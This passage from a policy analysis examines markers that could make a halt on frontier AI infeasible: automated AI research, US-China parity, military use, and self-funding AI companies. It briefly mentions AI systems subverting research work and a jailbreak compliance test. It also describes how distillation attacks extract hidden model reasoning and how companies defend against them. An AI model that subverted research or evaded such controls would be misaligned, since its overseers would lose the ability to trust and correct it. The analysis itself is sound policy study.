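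Some evidence supports this. If experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't produce an explosion. Another study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at the small scale to which a halt would confine the work. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that some algorithmic advances need no experiments at all. They regard the evidence on compute as mixed.

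Whether governments could use the switch depends on who has the model. While only its developer has it, the copies run mostly in a few known data centres. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause specific research workloads there, and Barnett proposes monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to remove the weights. The developer could also return to an older model that couldn't do the research. Customers would get a somewhat worse model, but this kind of halt would still be feasible.

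A halt would be much harder to achieve if someone stole or published the weights of a model that can automate AI research, because even unregistered clusters could then run it. Hobbyists and small firms might not get far, since running the model would leave them few chips for experiments.

A state outside the agreement would be a more serious problem. Norland, the fictional country with 5,000 H100s, could run the model on 1,000 of them and, on the assumptions used earlier, get the work of about 20,000 researchers. At full rated speed, the other 4,000 could run experiments totaling about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year, 120 times the limit that MIRI's draft sets for a single training run. Before the theft, Norland would have needed to recruit human researchers from a small group of people whom other governments were watching.

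Even if governments then seized Norland's chips, they couldn't remove what the automated researchers had already discovered. A better training method may be short enough to email, and it would work on anyone else's hardware.

### Where the threshold might lie

There is no agreement on how much automation would be too much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside companies. It proposes measures such as how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems subvert the work, but gives no level at which a government should act. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI haven't proposed levels at which their own automation measures would trigger limits either.

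Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it, according to thezvi. In November, McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stood relative to the policy. Crossing this threshold wouldn't show that a halt had become infeasible, because most of the acceleration could still depend on human researchers.

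A more useful threshold for a halt is whether AI systems can make the important advances without the few people who make them now. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. By this account, METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about that judgement. Until AI can make those contributions, limits on human researchers would still slow the work considerably, but anyone who evaded the limits would get much more done than in 2024.

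## Capability parity between the United States and China

Only governments can impose the limits on chips, published weights and research that a halt requires, and American politicians have a ready reason not to: if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would build the next models instead. People who treat this as a marker think the reason becomes decisive at parity, when the capability gap is so small that neither country can slow down without expecting the other to overtake it. Their argument has four premises:

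1. The rival is close behind.
2. Whichever country slows down will be overtaken.
3. Being overtaken is worse than the risk of continuing.
4. The two countries can't reach an agreement that each could check.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article by Qi (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

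Dario Amodei shares the worry but draws a milder conclusion. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. On this view, the number of months in the lead limits how much time the United States can devote to safety.

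### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses that estimate as the baseline for an analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed down. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. Researchers measure this gap the same way they measure the lag between open and closed models.

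Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

A small difference in benchmark scores can hide a long time lag between the two countries, especially on tests where every good model gets close to full marks. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the difference in performance between their top models at just 2.7%. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the best American model recently scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That index had just changed its methods, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

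Some forecasts imply a gap longer than seven months. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have an equivalent before the end of the year, and the American think-tank IAPS expected one in February 2027, which would mean gaps of about eight and ten months. Tom's Hardware reports that new American restrictions could widen the gap to as much as nine months, up from an earlier estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. It gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible given the known sources of the American lead.

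### Sixteen to one, or nine to one

The United States has a much bigger lead in chips than in models. ChinaTalk describes how the Institute for Progress tried to reconcile the two:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
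3. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what the benchmarks show.

Each further step in capability requires multiplying compute by some factor, so the lead in months grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 13 / 4 = 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times the compute. 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

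The evidence for the third step is scarce. The institute calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. The estimate fits the observed gap, but other Chinese advantages could also explain it. For example, Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and should find more of the efficient methods.

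ChinaTalk prefers to call China's gains from American work "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. A company that stays a few months behind can copy methods others have proved, and can buy training data and practice tasks for its models after the price has fallen. It may also steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work.

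The research organisation Forethought uses a lower ratio of 9 to 1 in America's favour (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). This ratio covers all the AI each country could run, in business and the armed forces as well as in research, whereas the institute's figure compares only the leading AI companies.

| American advantage | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country produces | 80,000 Hours |
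| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the leading companies, including rented chips | Institute for Progress |
| 9 to 1 | AI compute available to each country as a whole | Parrack |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American company and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

Parrack uses the last ratio to estimate research speed. More compute lets a company run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He reckons that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast if both companies' models are equally capable, which is close to a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). By the same rule, an American company could match its Chinese rival's speed with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the rival, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and would still have 43% of its chips free for safety and security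 work.

This is the core of Parrack's argument that the United States can accept pacing. The argument depends on the Chinese companies staying separate, and he considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. In his example, four Chinese companies of equal size would together have more compute than the leading American company.

### Distillation and the defences against it

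A company that wants to distil a stronger model sends it a huge number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning the model shows, and trains its own model to imitate them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. ChinaTalk reports that this campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks. In February, Anthropic had disclosed about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these, mainly on coding by AI agents. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

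Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. No outsider has confirmed either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

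ChinaTalk reports that Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some sell their users' prompts and the model's outputs as training data. It also reports that researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer can see its actions even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can run the code, keep what works and train on it. Coding ability is also the most helpful capability for building the next model, because most AI research is software work.

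### The chip-access rules of autumn 2026

Until recently, American export law covered the sale of advanced chips but not their remote use, a gap that Anthropic criticized in May in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing in 2025 to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

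On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese AI companies soon reported problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, according to Mint. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Z.ai has delayed its releases, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

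The largest Chinese companies have other sources of income and stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need to keep releasing new models to raise money, so a long delay could threaten their survival. Middlemen may still find chips for Chinese companies to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and China could let in some of the H200 chips that traders have reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

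The Institute for Progress figures allow a rough estimate of what the rules might achieve. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, which supply nearly a quarter of their computing power, the 16-to-1 ratio would rise to about 21 to 1, adding 1.3 months to the American lead. If they also lost their smuggled chips, which supply another fifth, the ratio would rise to about 29 to 1 and the total gain would be 2.8 months. These gains would extend the seven-month lead to between eight and ten months, consistent with the nine-month forecast. Ending distillation completely would add 6.5 months, more than twice as much as both chip measures together, but is less likely because many routes remain open.

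Mint expects the restrictions to hurt China for a time, then have less effect as Chinese chipmakers catch up. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Chinese firms could therefore take most of their home market, as UBS forecasts, and still leave the country far short of chips.

### Whether the country that slows is overtaken

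If Amodei's budget is taken literally and China keeps going at full speed, American companies advancing at a fraction *s* of China's speed lose 1 − *s* months of their lead every month. If the lead starts at *L* months, China catches up after *L* / (1 − *s*) months.

| American speed relative to China's | 7-month lead | 9-month lead | 13-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (a halt) | 7 months | 9 months | 13 months | 24 months |
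| Half | 14 months | 18 months | 26 months | 48 months |
| 80% | 35 months | 45 months | 65 months | 120 months |

The last column uses the top of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic's paper describes as a hoped-for US lead by 2028. Under moderate pacing, even today's lead lasts for years. But neither a seven-month lead nor a 24-month lead would sustain a halt for decades. A long unilateral halt would therefore fail even without parity, because any lead the United States could plausibly have would run out.

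The table does not account for the part of China's speed that comes from copying American models. If American companies halted in January 2027, Chinese companies could use the latest released models to catch up by about August. After that, they would have nothing new to copy. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese company working without American help reaches a given level about 13 months after the Americans, so China would begin to pass the level at which American companies stopped around February 2028.

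The real date could be earlier if the catch-up models speed up Chinese research, or later if export controls on chips hold. Parrack also considers the danger that the controls fail while the United States is moving slowly. A unilateral halt would probably give the United States seven to 13 months before a Chinese company took the lead. That would be enough time to open negotiations from a strong position, but hardly enough to build the inspection system that a lasting agreement needs.

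Pacing by limiting compute would give up less of the American lead. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical plan cuts the compute for capabilities research by a factor of about 3.4 (from 64% of the total to 19%). At 3.25 months per doubling, that would shorten the lead by 5.7 months, so a seven-month lead would shrink to little more than one month. ChinaTalk's analysis also concludes that limits on compute would use up much of the lead, but not necessarily all of it.

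Parrack adds that slower work may waste less time. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If steadier development avoided some of these setbacks, pacing would delay progress less than the compute calculations suggest.

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American companies kept developing models at full speed but held each one back for six more months of safety testing. If copying American models speeds Chinese companies up by about six months, they might not gain six months from the delay, because they would also get each model to copy six months later.

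Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027. If it releases the model at once, a Chinese company matches it seven months later, in August. If it waits until July, the Chinese company starts copying in July and matches the model in February 2028. The releases would still be seven months apart, but the gap between the best models that exist would have grown to 13 months.

The benefit of delaying a release is limited, because a Chinese company could reach the same level on its own after 13 months, and a much longer delay would let it release first. Such a delay would also do little for someone who wants a halt, because the companies would keep building more capable models in the meantime.

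### Whether being overtaken is worse than continuing

Anthropic's paper argues that parity would be dangerous. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could replace them. A government with the best model could also use a new military or hacking capability within weeks. Chinese companies also do less to test their models for dangers, and as of 2025 only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI tested models with openly malicious requests and a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of the requests and American models with only 8%.

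Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends. Its evidence also shows only that a Chinese lead would be bad, not that it would be worse than the danger of racing ahead, as the premise requires. Someone who thinks, as MIRI's researchers do, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone has no reason to prefer that an American company build it first. For someone who thinks the danger is small, or that American developers would handle it much better, staying ahead may be worth the risk. No benchmark can settle this disagreement, because it depends on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI and how much a careful leader could lower that probability.

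Anthropic's own argument also weakens the case for racing when the two countries are nearly level. The company warns that when Chinese companies are close behind, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate. On this account, a close race makes models more dangerous as well as bringing them sooner. Anthropic proposes building a lead large enough to leave room for caution.

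Losing first place on a benchmark might also matter less than the premise assumes. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5). He also notes that a lead means little if spies can steal the model, and that American companies aren't on course to protect themselves from a foreign government. A short lead would matter much more if automated research could quickly lengthen it, and that possibility is the best reason to fear falling even a few months behind.

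### How large a lead would be enough

Many people in Washington say the United States should first extend its lead and then consider slowing down. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, asked some of them how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better", in which case "get ahead first" can justify postponing regulation forever.

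Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet commentators still describe China as catching up or winning. Qian examines the other advantages they claim for China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but chips and memory limit its AI companies more than power does. It trains many scientists, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. As for data, Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and companies in both countries train largely on the same internet.

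Her argument explains why a wider gap might not change anyone's mind. Amodei is a partial exception, since he now supports using the existing lead to pace development. But he also wants democracies to keep that lead as large as possible, and he doesn't say how large it must be before they could safely start using it to slow down. Unless politicians say in advance how long a lead is enough, they can respond to a 12-month lead by asking for 24 months.

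### Halting alone and halting together

At parity, a country that halts alone falls behind almost at once. If both countries halt, neither has to give up a lead or accept permanent second place.

When one country is ahead, a mutual halt preserves its lead. The leader might like this, but the follower has reason to refuse, and Chinese commentators have interpreted the American debate this way. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Global Times that American companies want "others to slow down while they keep running". Other experts in Qi's article describe calls for a slowdown and the official refusal of a moratorium as two ways to contain China. China Daily, another state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

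These outlets are state-run and have an interest in discrediting limits on China. But Amodei's essay gives them some support, since he calls for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with slower development. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan slows China more than the United States. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for Trivium, says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

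Anthropic, by contrast, argues that productive talks are most likely when the United States has a large advantage, because the leader then has more influence over safety practices elsewhere. A leader can offer more, such as access to chips, and threaten more. This may be enough to win Chinese agreement on testing standards or a channel for warnings, but it seems less likely to persuade China to stop frontier AI development for good while it is behind.

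Parity would also make a mutual halt harder to keep. If the United States is seven months ahead when both countries stop, a secret Chinese project has to work for at least seven months before it gains an advantage, which gives inspectors time to find it. At parity, a secret project in either country could be ahead within weeks, so each government would want faster and more intrusive inspections. Even with equal models, the United States could restart with far more compute if the agreement collapsed, so Chinese negotiators might ask for limits on chip stocks before accepting a freeze.

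China's government has shown that it can hold its AI companies back. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies delayed model releases by three to six months in 2023 while regulators prepared rules on generative AI. Although the delays applied to releases and the regulators worried mostly about political content, the episode is evidence against the common assumption that China would never accept a slower pace.

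### The dialogue of autumn 2026

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a separate "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

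InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Disclosure may be the hardest of these to settle. Trivium's podcast suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that Beijing would withhold information after a serious AI incident.

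On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip restrictions came six days later, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

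Bessent then said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this new for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he gave no details about the guardrails or when negotiations would start. In Shenzhen that week, he had rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

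The United States and China have not made an agreement that either side could check. Nothing they announced in September or November included a compute threshold, a register of chips or a right to inspect data centres. The hosts of Sinocism's *Sharp China*, a podcast on Chinese politics, think a deal on pacing is unlikely. The fourth premise is the stronger claim that a checkable agreement is unavailable, but the two governments have yet to try for one. Trump and Xi may discuss AI again in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami.

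## Military use of frontier AI

Trump and Xi have reportedly reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. It concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop either country from building better models for its military.

Some people worry that a halt will become impossible once armed forces depend on frontier models, because their governments will refuse to give up better ones and will keep rivals' inspectors away from the sites that run them. Few people explicitly propose this as a marker. Alfour names the military as one of several institutions that could become too intertwined with AI to switch it off. Barnett treats military integration as part of society's growing dependence on AI, and separately discusses secret military sites as a problem for inspectors. Neither specifies how much military use would make a halt unachievable.

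### Degrees of reliance

Armed forces can rely on a model to very different degrees:

1. Office and analysis work. Staff use the model to summarise reports, write briefs and search documents. Without it, they work more slowly.
2. Targeting and operational planning. The model picks out possible targets in satellite images or compares plans of attack. People can still do this work, but they need more analysts and more time.
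3. Built-in dependence. A weapon or command system can't function without the model. An example would be a drone swarm too large for people to steer.

The marker also combines three claims about what a government will refuse to do, and they don't all need the same degree of reliance.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| It won't give up the models it already has | Built-in dependence, or operational use with no substitute |
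| It won't give up better models | It expects them to bring a military advantage, whatever it uses now |
| It won't admit inspectors | The chips do secret work, even if that is only office work |

The first claim matters only if a halt restricts inference, as it would have to if existing models were catastrophically dangerous. The second claim hardly depends on whether militaries already rely on AI, because a military that has never used a language model may still want the next one if a rival is about to get it. Military use strengthens the third claim most, since it puts AI chips in places that governments already keep secret.

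### What armed forces use so far

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In mid-2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Claude also ran on classified networks through partners such as the defence technology company Palantir (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*). In February 2026 xAI became the second company cleared for classified settings (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

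Much of the known use is office work. On GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, staff can use military versions of commercial models. One official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that staff must run any product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another said the platform couldn't yet run agents or read an inbox.

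Operational use is well documented too. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed replacing the Anthropic products then used in US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report syndicated by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who described how the military used them. Analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, and fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Al Jazeera reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according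 to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but that use is less well established.

No weapon or command system has been confirmed to need a frontier model to work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in February that federal law and department policy already barred autonomous weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, the American armed forces have therefore reached the second degree of reliance.

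Much less is public about how the Chinese armed forces use frontier AI. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, which gives the official direction but doesn't show what the military has since deployed. This uncertainty matters as much for inspections as the facts do, because American planners have to allow for programmes they can't see.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

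In 2026 the Defense Department tried to remove Claude, Anthropic's model, while using it in a war. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

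On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work. Hegseth gave his department six months to phase out Claude, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

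Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, in the case about the broader restrictions, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the designation violated the First Amendment. In Washington, the federal appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation. Its judges didn't want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*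 (2026). The ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his deadline. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

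People involved disagree about how smoothly the removal went. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude against Iran in the last days of September, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to describe an easy transition, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so the exact date of the removal is uncertain. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former defence official, thinks the delay shows that such models "are not just plug and play".

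The removal may also have been less complete than the October statement suggests. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it didn't for "war activities" or supply chain activities. His answer doesn't rule out other uses.

Even so, a government chose to give up a model during a war in which its forces were using it. This counts against the claim that operational use makes a particular model impossible to remove. But the department replaced Claude with other frontier models, so the episode doesn't show that it could do without all of them. Under a halt that restricted inference, the department would have no such replacement, and 220 days is probably too short an estimate for that case.

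The department also responded by relying on more companies. Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on any single model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily drop any one of them, so one company's refusal does less to restrain military use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of Trump's order that he shared Anthropic's red lines. But OpenAI had agreed to any lawful use of its tools, and its models were among the replacements.

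### Today's model and the next one

A military that depends on today's models doesn't necessarily depend on future ones. Under a halt that allowed inference, analysts could keep using every model they had, and engineers would still have plenty of room to build better tools around them. An American official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer took 20 minutes to do what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, but it implies that access to existing models could make some work twelve times faster.

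Michael's reasoning supports this distinction. He worried that the Pentagon's only model might be one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". That is a problem only while the frontier is moving. If both countries observed a halt, neither would advance and the United States would keep its lead.

The best evidence on the other side is the government's interest in Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber skills. The Pentagon wanted this new capability even though it had decided to stop relying on the company. In May, while Anthropic was still blacklisted, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch software vulnerabilities. In October, 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security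 Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

This suggests that the demand for better models comes from what they can do, and would exist even if the armed forces had never adopted earlier ones. So it would be a mistake to treat the first military deployment, or the first use in targeting, as the point when a halt became infeasible. Dependence could be different if it were built into a weapon. If engineers designed a weapon on the assumption that a better model would arrive in two years, a halt would deprive the military of the weapon as well as the upgrade. The armed forces could avoid this by refusing to buy systems that only work with models that don't yet exist.

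### Sites that inspectors can't enter

A mutual halt preserves the military balance only if both sides observe it, and neither can easily check the other's secret sites. Even chips installed to run models rather than train them can be a serious loophole. A military that wanted to run 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model at a secret site would need 13,000 H100s, at 13 per copy. At full rated speed, those chips would reach the training ceiling in MIRI's draft in less than a day. On the assumptions used for Norland, they would need almost eight years to go well beyond the best existing models. An exemption for military sites would therefore defeat a strict ceiling immediately, though a looser halt might last for some years despite the exemption.

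Inspectors could learn some things without entering a site. Barnett suggests using satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply chain records to check that chips haven't gone to unmonitored facilities. If each H100 draws about 1.2 kilowatts, the site in this example needs about 16 megawatts. A rival that measured the power supply could put a rough upper limit on the number of chips, though newer chips do more calculations with the same power. But it couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were analysing drone footage or training a new model.

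Governments could agree to limit each military to a fixed number of chips, small enough that training a much better model would take decades. Or they could restrict secret sites to the inference-only chips that Holliday's group proposes, if engineers could make them impossible to convert for training. Either way, inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and deliveries, and would need to know less about what happened inside the sites. Each side would still have to trust that the other had no hidden stock of ordinary chips.

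The Anthropic dispute suggests that the Pentagon would resist more intrusive controls. It refused limits that an American company had built into its model, partly because it feared the company might use them to interfere with operations. It would have much stronger reasons to reject the off switches in Plan A, which Beijing could also use. Negotiators would probably have to leave such switches out of military chips and find another way to show that those chips weren't training anything.

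Barnett thinks world leaders today are unlikely to accept checks as intrusive as those in the START treaties, but might if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. A leader who had refused to admit inspectors could later let them in without dismantling anything, even if the armed forces used AI every day.

War between the United States and China would be harder to recover from. Barnett expects it would rule out even basic diplomacy, let alone negotiations over inspections, and could push both sides to build more advanced AI in the hope of a decisive advantage. He thinks rebuilding diplomatic channels would be extraordinarily difficult, even if leaders on both sides came to see AI as a threat to human survival.

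## AI companies that can pay for their own training

AI companies earn little of their income from military contracts. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion. Most of the money these companies spend comes from investors and, increasingly, ordinary customers.

This proposed marker is reached when an AI company's revenue from customers covers the cost of training its next model. Investors can then no longer stop the training by refusing to fund it.

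The marker has no well-known advocate. Barnett's fifteen pathways include the political influence of AI companies but not their ability to fund themselves. The most similar idea is Kokotajlo's 2020 example, in which AI systems earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their improvement. His example depends on the political effects of that money and doesn't involve investors. The argument about investors is still worth testing because one company may have reached the threshold in 2026.

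### Three meanings of "self-funding"

Suppose a model costs 1 to train. Over its life, customers pay 3 to use it and the company spends 1 running it, so the model earns 2 before training costs. Its successor will cost 5 to train. Whether this company counts as paying for its own training depends on which of three thresholds people mean.

| Threshold | Test | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The model covers its serving costs | Customers pay more than it costs to run the model for them | Met: 3 is more than 1 |
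| The model repays its training | What is left after serving costs exceeds the cost of training it | Met: 2 is more than 1 |
| The model pays for its successor | What is left also covers the next, dearer model | Not met: 2 is less than 5 |

The company has a profitable product and still needs 3 from investors.

Dario Amodei gave a steeper version in 2025 on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. In his example, a model trained for $100 million in 2023 earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on the next one. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third. Amodei called the example cartoonish, and it mostly leaves out the cost of serving customers.

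He expected the losses to end in one of two ways. Models might become too expensive to make any larger, which would leave a very profitable business, or they might stop improving, which would leave one bad investment. In both cases the company would start to cover its own costs because it had stopped scaling up, and such a company poses little threat to a halt.

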